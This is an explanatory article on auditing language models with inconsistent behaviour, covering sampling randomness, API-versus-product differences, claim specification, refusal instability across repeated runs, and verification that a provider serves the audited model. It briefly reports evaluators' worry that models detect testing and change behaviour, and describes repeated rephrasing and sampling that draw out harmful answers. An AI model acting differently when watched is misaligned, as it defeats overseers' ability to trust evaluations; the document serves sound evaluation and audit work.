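# Auditing large language models when their behaviour is inconsistent: who decides whether a model is trustworthy

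## What it means to audit a model that does not always behave the same way

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies also build them into search engines, hospital software and customer service. In an audit of a language model, an independent auditor systematically examines the model's behaviour and judges whether it meets a stated standard. For example, an auditor might check whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent.

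A company's accounts stay the same each time an auditor reads them, but a language model may refuse a request in one run of a test and comply in the next. It may also answer differently when the wording changes, when the user appears to be a doctor, or when the request comes through another product. Two competent auditors can therefore test the same model and reach opposite verdicts, and someone has to work out why they differ before either verdict is much use.

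### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token in what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a "weighted random choice", adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each draw. If token *i* has the score s_i and the temperature is T, its probability is e^(s_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens could open a reply, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Sure" with a score of 1. The software draws "Sorry" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero it takes the most likely token. NYU's guide *Effect of Temperature* illustrates the range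 with the sentence "The sun is shining and the sky is". At a low temperature the model will probably always finish it with "blue", while at 2.0 it might produce "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today".

One randomly sampled token early in an answer can determine the rest, because each token constrains the ones after it. For example, a reply that opens with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) concludes that at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question even when the context is the same.

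Testers often set the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time, but the answers often still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the lab's demonstration that 1,000 runs at temperature zero gave 80 different completions, and that all 1,000 became identical once the lab used software whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size.

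According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these rounding differences have little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An auditor should probably expect the most inconsistency on borderline requests, where the model is close to evenly split between refusing and complying.

A repeatable answer can still mislead. Suppose a model that answers only yes or no gives the harmful answer on 40% of runs at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it gives the harmless answer every time, so the tester records no failures. *GYROval* cites Miller, who argues that testing at temperature zero can bias an estimate or make it noisier. In his true/false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4.

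Auditors cannot choose the temperature for several leading models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature but the default, and adds that zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" anyway. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature but ignores it, so a tester who had not read the documentation would believe that setting it to zero had removed the randomness. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting a graduate economics exam, reports sending that model the same problem twice at temperature zero. The final answers matched, but the derivations differed token by token.

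### Four reasons why two audits disagree

If two auditors send the same text to the same configuration, any difference between their results comes from chance variation between runs. A configuration is the exact system under test, made up of the model version, instructions, tools, settings, safeguards and interface. An auditor can isolate chance variation by repeating a test with nothing changed.

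A model's behaviour can also vary with context, which is everything it receives besides the request itself, including any sign of who the user is. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it can read, and that an unclear instruction in such a file may cause it to stop work early. If two auditors have different files in the working folder, one could therefore see the model finish a task while the other sees it stop partway. Context may also reveal that the model is being tested, and evaluators interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) worry that models increasingly detect this and change their behaviour.

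*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rough comparison of the effects of chance and changes of input on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. At temperature zero, it found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the input stayed the same and in 57% when the input varied. These figures count two refusals in different words as two outputs, so the model's decision could change much less often.

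Disagreement between raters is separate from inconsistency in the model. A rater is the person or language model that scores an answer, and two raters can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model complied. Raters can disagree even on simple judgments. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on AI audits in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, and their screeners agreed on whether to include 82% of the first 50 papers. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

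The last source is search. Investigators choose what to ask, when to follow up and when to stop, so one may find a weakness that another never looked for. What they find also depends on how long they have to search. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

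Keeping these problems separate is useful because a remedy for one does little for the others. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they do not correct a rater who counts every hedged answer as safe. Better raters will not help if nobody asked the question that makes the model fail.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation measures a model's behaviour or ability and produces a result such as "the model refused 94% of these requests". Anyone can run one, including the company that built the model. In an audit, a person or organisation independent of the developer judges the result against a standard and answers for the verdict. Certification goes further, because an authorised body formally states that a system meets a standard. Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor or certifying body is competent and impartial.

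Public debate often blurs the difference between an auditor and an evaluator. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies unveiled a document containing a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. Working with an evaluator who supplies only a table of scores, with no standard and no verdict, could satisfy that pledge.

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity and reporting the result to those concerned. It proposes three layers of audit, each of which informs the others. A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes the model, a model audit examines the model itself after initial training and before release, and an application audit examines a product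 built on it. The layers suit inconsistent models quite well, because a model that passes by itself may fail inside a product with other instructions and tools. Mökander and colleagues covered what to audit, when and by which criteria, but deliberately left open who should do it.

Three years later the published work still falls short of the definition. Davis and colleagues took three conditions from aerospace, where audits of how parts work together go back to the 1960s:

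- the auditors are external and independent;
- they follow a systematic, traceable process under a standard or certification framework;
- they gather evidence at the level of the claim, so that a claim about a whole system rests on tests of the whole system.

The background to the last condition is two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and the pilots lacked training in countering its errors. The corresponding mistake with a language model is to test the model alone and then vouch for the product built on it. Davis and colleagues point to one paper that claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the model inside them.

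Davis and colleagues started from 4,259 documents and kept 58 for their review. Over half name no explicit auditor role, nearly 75% use an internal auditing approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Together, the papers assess 33 qualities using more than 28 approaches. All of them consider more than the model itself, but only because the reviewers excluded papers that did not. The reviewers conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than auditing.

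The review's search ended in November 2024 and favoured academic databases over industry work, and about two-thirds of the papers propose an audit without carrying one out. The review is therefore good evidence about what researchers publish as audits, but weaker evidence about the audits companies have commissioned since the search ended.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude towards a model, while trustworthiness is a property of the model itself. Either can exist without the other. A patient may trust a chatbot because it is polite and quick, even though it gets one drug dose in fifty wrong, and a cautious engineer may distrust a model that would always have worked for her. A survey can measure users' trust, but only tests of the model provide evidence of whether that trust is justified.

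The audit literature does not always keep the two separate. Of the papers that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 27.6% list "trust" among the qualities they assess, and one uses the word to cover fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. A model could do well on transparency and badly on safety, and a single verdict on "trust" would hide the difference.

An auditor who calls a model trustworthy is making a claim about how often it fails and in which situations. She is also choosing a tolerance, the highest failure rate at which the model still passes. Testing can estimate the failure rate, with some margin of error. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 requests. That is excellent for a tool that suggests email titles, but for a service that answers a million medical questions a day it means 1,000 failures daily, and the people affected may not be the people who profit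 from the service. Further testing can't show which rate is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm a failure does, who bears it and what they get in return.

Many audits make this choice without much discussion. Of the 58 papers in the review, 20 (34.5%) use pass/fail verdicts or similar categories. Fewer than 5% of the 58 refer to an established standard or certification, so at least 18 of those 20 must decide what counts as a pass without one.

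### Two auditors and one assistant

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain wants to put a chat assistant on its website and claims that the assistant never recommends more than the maximum dose of a painkiller for a child. It sets the tolerance at 2% of answers and hires two auditors, Marsh and Ortega.

Marsh writes 200 questions in advance and sends each one once, directly to the model. She counts 2 failures, or 1%, and passes the assistant. Ortega works through the chain's website, posing as a worried parent. He settles on 50 questions and asks each one four times. He counts 14 failures in 200 answers, or 7%, and fails the assistant.

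They agree to trade materials. Marsh first reruns her own 200 questions unchanged, and this time she finds 5 failures. At 2.5% she would have failed the assistant too, so chance alone could have reversed her verdict. Ortega then sends his questions directly to the model instead of through the website, and his count drops from 14 failures to 9. Part of the drop may also be chance, but the website adds an instruction to reassure anxious parents, which Marsh's tests never included.

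Next they read each other's transcripts. Marsh accepts only 10 of Ortega's original 14 failures. In the other four, the assistant gave too high a dose but also advised the parent to check with a pharmacist, so she scores them as safe. The largest difference is in how they searched. Whenever the assistant refused, Ortega asked again in another way, and he built his final 50 questions around the phrasings that worked. His 7% is therefore the failure rate for a parent who keeps rephrasing the question. Marsh's figure is closer to the rate for ordinary customers, though she guessed at what they ask.

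Suppose they now agree on the configuration, questions, number of runs and scoring, and together arrive at 1.5%. The assistant passes because this is below the 2% limit, which the pharmacy chain chose by itself. A parent who learned that 3 in 200 answers recommend too much could still object to that limit.

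## Stating the claim and fixing the system under test

Marsh and Ortega disagreed partly because the pharmacy chain hired them before deciding what it wanted to know. The chain claimed that its assistant never recommends too much painkiller for a child, then allowed 2% of answers to do so. It also did not specify which customers' questions the 2% applied to, or whether the auditors should test the website or the model behind it.

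### The parts of a testable claim

To make "the model is trustworthy" a testable claim, the auditor and client need to agree in writing on the behaviour, the population of uses, the configuration, the tolerance, the confidence and how long the result will remain valid.

The behaviour is whatever counts as a failure, defined precisely enough that two people would score the same answer the same way. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. One failure they looked for was "confident confabulation", which they counted when a question rested on a false premise and the model, instead of declining or challenging the premise, gave a substantive answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A definition like this would have settled how to score the four answers on which Marsh and Ortega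 disagreed.

The population of uses is the set of requests and users that a failure rate describes. Apple's model confabulated on 69% of 110 false-premise questions. It wrongly declined 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, but refused 18% of 310 harmless texts it was asked to summarise. Its rate of unjustified refusal could therefore be reported as 0.7% or 18%, depending on the population.

The configuration and the tolerance have the meanings given earlier. Confidence describes how rarely the audit procedure would pass a system whose true failure rate is too high. The period of validity sets the date or event after which nobody should rely on the verdict.

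*Response to Consultation*, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), gives a similar list. AIUC is a startup that certifies and insures AI systems, and it was advising the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For high-risk uses, AIUC wants every assurance conclusion to identify the system, the uses and limits within which it may run (its "operating envelope"), the evidence, the remaining risks, the changes that require a new assessment, and the person accountable for the decision. AIUC earns money from such assessments, but an auditor could adopt the list without hiring AIUC.

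### An average, a worst case and a single failure

"Fewer than 2% of answers to our customers recommend too much" is a claim about an average. Testing it requires a sample of questions that resembles what customers ask, with common questions counting for more than rare ones. Ortega's final 50 questions aren't such a sample, because he built them around phrasings that had already worked.

An average can also hide a group of users whom the system fails every time. If one parent in 100 asks for the dose in teaspoons, and the assistant gets all of those answers wrong and every other answer right, its error rate is 1% and it passes.

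A bound on the failure rate in the worst situation would catch this. The pharmacy might claim that the assistant fails less than 5% of the time in each of 12 listed situations, one of which is a parent asking in teaspoons. The auditor then needs enough runs in each situation, and Marsh's 200 questions, sent once each, reveal very little about any single situation. The claim also covers only the listed situations. Testing cannot establish a bound for every possible wording, because there are too many to try.

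Chance makes the worst result in a batch look worse than it is. Suppose an assistant fails 2% of the time on every one of 50 items, and the auditor runs each item four times. There is a 98% chance that at least one item will show a failure, which gives it a measured failure rate of 25% or higher. The auditor should rerun the worst-looking items and base the estimate on the new runs.

The third kind of claim is that a failure exists. One transcript is enough to support it, provided that the auditor also reports the configuration, the full context and the number of attempts. Others need the number of attempts to judge how many runs it may take to reproduce the failure. If the failure occurs on one run in 100, a sceptic who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it and may wrongly conclude that the auditor was mistaken. For the same reason, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence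 that no failure exists.

An average is probably suitable for errors that are tolerable when rare, such as spelling mistakes. If a single failure could kill many people, the client may only need to know that such a failure exists. Marsh's first result supported a claim about an average, and Ortega's supported a claim that failures exist, so both could have been right.

### One claim in full

The pharmacy chain could have given its auditors something like this:

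> From 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers to parents who ask how much paracetamol to give a child under 12 state a dose above the maximum on the product leaflet. An answer that states too high a dose is a failure even if it also advises the parent to ask a pharmacist. The population is the questions that parents sent to the chain's pharmacists through its web form in September 2026, each counted as often as it occurred. It excludes follow-up questions and questions in languages other than English. The system is the public website as a customer reaches it without logging in. It consists of the dated model version, the chain's instruction file of 1 October, its dose table, the default settings and the supplier's safety filter. The audit procedure would pass a system with a true failure rate of 2% or more in at most 5 audits out of 100. The verdict expires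 on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the chain or a supplier changes any part of the system, or if the maximum dose changes.

This claim is about an average, for parents who ask once. It does not cover Ortega's persistent parent, and a chain worried about such parents would need a second claim with its own test. The September questions are also a substitute for those parents will ask in the winter, which nobody has seen yet. If a flu outbreak brings in many parents of small babies, the September questions may be a poor substitute.

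A study from Duke University suggests that it is worth defining the system as the website, and not just as the model version.

### The same model through ChatGPT and the API

An API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model. Most evaluators test through one, because copying thousands of answers out of a chat window by hand takes too long. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the API and the chat window give the same answers to health questions.

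The team took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation website and sent them to two OpenAI models in April 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant was then the default in ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was available to paying users. Each model received every question three times through the API and three times through ChatGPT, in a fresh session each time, which produced 600 answers. For the API, the team left the system instructions empty and otherwise matched the settings to ChatGPT's as closely as it could.

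In August the team added ChatGPT Health, a health service inside ChatGPT that ran on GPT-5.3. It activated for only 42 of the 50 questions and gave another 126 answers.

| Average across questions | GPT-5.3: API | GPT-5.3: ChatGPT | GPT-5.3: ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4: API | GPT-5.4: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
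| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Answers with an emoji | 0.7% | 36.7% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers that ask the user for more information | 54.0% | 76.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| Answers that limit the model's role with "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 42.0% | 24.7% |

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's, contained more lists and more often included requests for details from the patient. With GPT-5.4, all three differences reversed. An auditor can't measure the gap once and use it to correct later API results, because a correction based on GPT-5.3 would have adjusted the GPT-5.4 results in the wrong direction.

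Even the difference in length depends on what the tester counts. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT showed a short preamble before each answer. Excluding the preamble, the ChatGPT answers averaged 380 words, compared with 425 for the API.

Some of these differences could affect safety. An assistant that asks for a child's weight before suggesting a dose is probably safer than one that guesses. GPT-5.4's rate of asking for more information differed by almost 25 percentage points between the two routes.

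GPT-5.4 could also search the web, and Pu and colleagues compared the pages it cited. They measured overlap as the number of pages two answers shared divided by the number of different pages cited across both. Two answers that cite six pages each and share one have an overlap of 1/11, or 9%. When the same question went through the same route twice, the overlap was about 17–18%. Between the API and ChatGPT, it fell to 10.9%. When they compared websites instead of individual pages, it fell from about 39% to 29.8%. Most of the variation in cited pages would therefore have appeared without any change of route. The team needed three runs per question because, with only one, they could have mistaken this chance variation for an effect of the interface.

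The medical content varied less. The team listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. For GPT-5.3, these overlapped by 65.3% within a route and 61.5% between the API and ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 61.9% and 58.6%. The levels of care that answers mentioned, from self-care to calling an ambulance, did not differ by a statistically significant amount between routes.

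This is somewhat reassuring for people who audit through the API, but perhaps not very, because the study did not score whether answers were correct or safe and so does not show which route is more dangerous. GPT-5.4 itself extracted the medical content, using prompts that clinicians had reviewed. With 50 questions and three runs, the team could also easily have missed a harmful answer that one route gives once in 200 times and the other never gives.

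### Why an API audit may not cover the product

A chat product gives the model its own instructions, safeguards and tools, and may add the user's medical records or memories of earlier conversations. OpenAI does not publish everything it adds to ChatGPT, so an outsider can't rebuild the product through the API. Pu and colleagues also switched off or avoided memory, past conversations, connected records and personal settings. Ordinary users have many of these on, so the gap could well be wider for them.

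The team mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care when he had a blood clot in his lung. As far as the study reports, no court has tested that allegation, but an audit that sends single questions through an empty API session could not have detected such a failure.

Testers may not reach the product they set out to test. ChatGPT Health failed to activate for eight questions, all of which were about someone else's health. A parent's question about a child's dose is also about someone else's health, so an auditor who selected ChatGPT Health and sent it parents' questions might be testing ordinary ChatGPT without noticing.

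Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers of consumer health AI provide an API that reproduces what consumers get, at a scale researchers can use. Until one exists, an auditor can run the large test through the existing API and repeat a random sample of it by hand in the consumer product. If the results differ, the verdict should cover only the API. An API audit is still the right audit for a company that builds its own product on that API, as long as the auditor uses the company's instructions and settings.

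### When several firms shape one system

The mismatch can also start with the developer's own figures. Apple's technical report gives results for versions of its model with an adapter, an add-on trained for a task such as summarising. Outside developers can't use that adapter through the public framework, so Pandey and colleagues tested the general model, which those developers can put in their apps. They don't dispute Apple's figures, and they limit their own to the public version at the time of the study. Both sets can be accurate, but Apple's results with the adapter don't describe the model an outside developer can ship.

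What she adds to the model can also change the verdict. Turning on Apple's more permissive safety setting changed the refusal result for only one of 304 texts. A small piece of software around the model had a much larger effect. It sent the model the same question several times and withheld the answer when the replies were inconsistent, which cut confident confabulation from 75% to 3% in the team's test. This check required more computing and left more questions unanswered. Two apps running the same Apple model could therefore deserve opposite verdicts if only one used the check.

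In many products, no single company controls all the parts. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe an imaginary workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a second firm's software classifies the combination as a mental health crisis. A language model from a third source then writes a crisis response. The employee's passing remark ends up in a formal report, even though each part may have done what its maker intended.

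Neumann and Singh argue that each firm in such a supply chain usually sees and controls only its own part. An audit of the model alone misses how the parts interact, while an audit of the finished application can detect a bad result but often can't trace its cause. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish how often such failures occur. It explains why auditors need access to the parts when the client wants to know which supplier must fix a fault.

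The configuration record should list each component, its version and the firm that can change it. Otherwise the pharmacy chain may promise not to change the assistant for three months, and its supplier may still replace the safety filter during that time.

### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

A provider could show the auditor one model and later serve customers a cheaper one. Auditors can look for statistical changes in the answers, but a provider who knows the test may be able to evade it. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a stronger check in *IMMACULATE*, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

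The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model it promises to run. The commitment binds the provider to that model without revealing the model's contents. As the server answers each request, it also commits to the scores from which it chose each token.

The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. She reveals who she is and demands a proof only after receiving an answer. The server must then recompute the scores with the promised model at full numerical precision and prove how much they differ from the ones it recorded. Rounding makes honest answers differ slightly, so the auditor doesn't expect an exact match. A smaller model, or the same model run with less precise arithmetic to save money, produces many more large differences.

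Checking every answer would be far too slow, since producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. The scheme works because a provider must cheat on a good share of requests to save much money. Suppose it cheats on 10% of them, and the check recognises only 1% of the cheated answers. Each audited request then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the provider. The chance of missing it on all *N* requests is 0.999^*N*, and this falls to 5% when

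*N* = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

Auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats, whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. The number needed depends on how often the provider cheats. If it cheats on 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 30,000.

In experiments with open models, the check detected between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted smaller model. Answers computed with cruder arithmetic were harder to detect, at rates between 1.3% and 10.3%, so the 1% in the example is cautious. At a 42% detection rate, about 70 audited requests would be enough to catch a provider that cheats on a tenth of its traffic.

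The example also assumes that the check never raises a false alarm. Guo and colleagues saw none in thousands of honest answers and estimated the rate at below 1 in 100,000. To be safe, they would tolerate up to three flagged answers in a day's 3,000. With that allowance, the same cheating provider has at least a 30% chance of being caught on any one day, but is very unlikely to go undetected for a month.

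The scheme has limits that matter for a safety audit. It assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests and would cheat only to save money. A company that wanted a good verdict might give a suspected auditor a more careful and more expensive model. The proof covers only the model's computation, so it would not reveal a new instruction on the pharmacy's website. Someone also has to persuade the provider to take part, although recording the scores slowed its service by 1% or less in the tests.

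### Expiry, updates and retesting

An audit's verdict can become outdated when the tested model is updated or withdrawn. The Duke team collected its main data between 1 and 22 April, after an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and just before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. When the team returned in August to test ChatGPT Health, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT, so one of the products the study described was already unavailable when it came out in September.

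A model's name only partly fixes the system under test. The API name for GPT-5.4 pointed to a version dated 5 March, but GPT-5.3 had a name ending in "latest", which can point to a different model after an update. A dated version is better for an audit, though it fixes only the model and not the instructions or filters that a product adds. For the August tests, the Duke team relied on OpenAI's release notes, which listed no update to GPT-5.3 since April. If a company leaves a change out of its notes, an outside auditor may learn of it only when the answers change.

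In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists changes that should trigger a new assessment:

- a new model version, provider or safety setting;
- different instructions, data sources, tools, permissions or memory;
- a new group of customers, country or intended use;
- a serious incident, a new threat or a newly discovered capability.

A verdict can therefore stop applying even though the software has not changed. The pharmacy's assistant might do well with parents who write in English, then do badly once the chain opens its website to customers who write in other languages.

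AIUC prefers a targeted retest to a full one when the operator can show which parts of the system a change did not affect. That is sensible for a new spending limit on a payment tool. It is riskier for a new model version, because the differences in the Duke study reversed between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. After a model change, the auditor should probably assume that any earlier result could have changed until a fresh sample suggests otherwise.

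Auditors also retest on a schedule because some changes go unannounced. AIUC requires this in its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers AI agents (systems that use software tools to act for a user). *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer service agent, states that the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical tests are run at least every three months. AIUC runs the tests, which involve thousands of adversarial scenarios, and issues the certificate. An outside firm collects the other audit evidence. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first firm authorised to do so.

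Security specialist Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A buyer may later find that a valid certificate covers a different setup from the one she bought. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), warns more generally in *Schellman CEO* that customers can mistake a favourable AI assessment with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement, though her firm has an obvious interest in selling more thorough assessments.

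Quarterly testing still leaves gaps. The March update to GPT-5.3 Instant and the release of GPT-5.5 were 38 days apart, so a system that follows its supplier's latest model could change twice between scheduled tests. If the first change came the day after a test, customers could use untested versions for almost three months. An operator can close most of that gap by staying on a dated model version and testing the next one before switching to it.

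## How many times to run each test

When Marsh repeated her 200 questions unchanged, her count of failures rose from 2 to 5. After an auditor has settled which claim and which system to test, she still has to decide how many answers to collect and how many of them should be repeats.

An item is one test question or scenario with fixed wording and setting, and a run is one execution of an item. An auditor can get 1,000 answers by running ten items 100 times each or 1,000 items once each, but the two sets support different claims.

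### How often a refusal changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four small open models refuse harmful requests. He took 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent each one to each model 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

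Larsen's stability index for a request is the number of runs with the most common label, divided by the total number of runs:

index = (runs with the most common label) / (all runs)

If a model refuses 14 times, partly complies 4 times and complies twice, the index is 14/20, or 0.7. Larsen calls a request unstable when its index is below 0.8. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that complies with a harmful request all 20 times gets the maximum score of 1.

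| Share of the 876 requests | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed at least once in all 20 runs | 18.4% | 27.3% | 26.3% | 27.7% |
| Index below 0.8 | 6.7% | 10.4% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Label changed in five runs at temperature 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Label changed in five runs at temperature 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The top row combines chance with the effect of changing the temperature, so the bottom row is a better guide to what two auditors using the same configuration might see. All these rates also depend on the number of runs. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time and a refusal otherwise, it has an 18% chance of showing both labels in 20 runs and a 63% chance in 100.

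Some of the label changes are between a refusal and a partial answer. The average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when he counted them as compliance.

The instability is also concentrated in one kind of request. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall figures may therefore reflect requests for song lyrics and book passages more than requests about weapons.

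Larsen worked alone and tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. He leaves open whether larger models are equally unstable. The judge also adds some noise. A second judge labelled answers from two of the models, and keeping only the answers on which both judges agreed cut the share of requests with a change from 26.8% to 17.5%.

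### What three runs can miss

Larsen recommends at least three runs per request for a benchmark, and ten or more for a decision about deployment. He based this on the Llama answers. For each request he drew some of the 20 runs at random and compared their majority label with the majority label of all 20. One run matched 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1%, five runs 96.3% and ten runs 97.8%.

These percentages are somewhat too high, because he compared the runs he drew with a set of 20 that included them. When he drew ten runs, they made up half of that set.

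A bigger problem for a safety audit is that a majority label ignores rare failures. Suppose a model refuses a request in 18 of 20 runs and complies in 2. The majority label is "refusal", and the majority of three runs drawn at random from the 20 will match it 98% of the time. But 72% of the time all three runs will be refusals, so the tester won't learn from them that the model can fail.

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of not appearing in a given run, and (1 − *p*)^*n* of not appearing in any of *n* independent runs. For example, ten runs will miss a failure that occurs in 10% of runs about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

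| True failure rate | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

Three runs are reasonable for finding out what a model usually does with a request, but too few to reliably show whether it ever does something dangerous.

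Larsen also estimated how many attempts a persistent user would need to get full compliance. Across the four models, 454 combinations of model and request produced full compliance at least once, and the median expected number of attempts for these was two. This median leaves out most failures that occur less than once in 20 runs, because 20 runs would usually not have revealed them.

### Why temperature zero is not a shortcut

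At temperature zero, one run of Llama matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time, and Larsen concludes that one run is enough at that setting. Running each test once would save a lot of money, but the match rate only shows that the model's behaviour at temperature zero is fairly repeatable.

Even that repeatability is incomplete, because the rounding errors described earlier can still change a token when the two leading candidates have almost equal scores. Larsen compared five answers to each request at temperature zero, and all five matched character for character for 73.4% of requests with Llama and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5.

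Some of the label changes at temperature zero came from the judge rather than the model. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for 154 requests, but the judge labelled that text inconsistently for 9 of those requests. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested whether the arithmetic alone can change an audit's verdict. They had models classify people from public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, then checked the decisions for differences between groups such as men and women. They kept the model, records, decision threshold and audit code fixed, and varied the chip and the precision of the calculations.

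A language model with 4 billion parameters made the same 204,204 decisions on three chips when it used strict 32-bit arithmetic. A faster format that rounds more heavily changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, or about 1 in 5,000, and the changed decisions were often about different people on the two chips. No verdicts changed under the tests Zhang and Chu planned in advance. In a later check that weighted the records to represent the population, one gap between groups rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501, crossing the limit of 0.05.

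Cheaper ways of running a model had larger effects. Zhang and Chu ran a model of 24 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, and it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. The gap between the sexes fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so a failed audit became a pass. When they made the 8-bit version select the same number of people as the original, it failed the audit again, so they don't conclude that it is fairer. The 8-bit setup also changed the model's stored numbers and the software that ran it, so the arithmetic may not be the only cause.

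A configuration reversed a pass or fail at the original thresholds only when the sampling error already put the verdict in doubt. Numerical precision therefore seems to matter mainly in close calls. However, Zhang and Chu read each decision from the scores for a single token, and a long answer has many more places to diverge. They propose that auditors list the acceptable numerical settings in advance and report how the verdict varies across them, separately from the sampling error. An auditor of a hosted model would need the provider to disclose its settings.

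Testing at temperature zero can also miss failures that customers will see, as in the earlier example of a model that answers only yes or no. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. With one answer per request at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

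Both the temperature and the number of runs changed between those figures. With so many runs, the judge also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged just 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would be flagged at least once even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Still, the gap is large enough that an auditor should test each request repeatedly, at the temperature customers will get.

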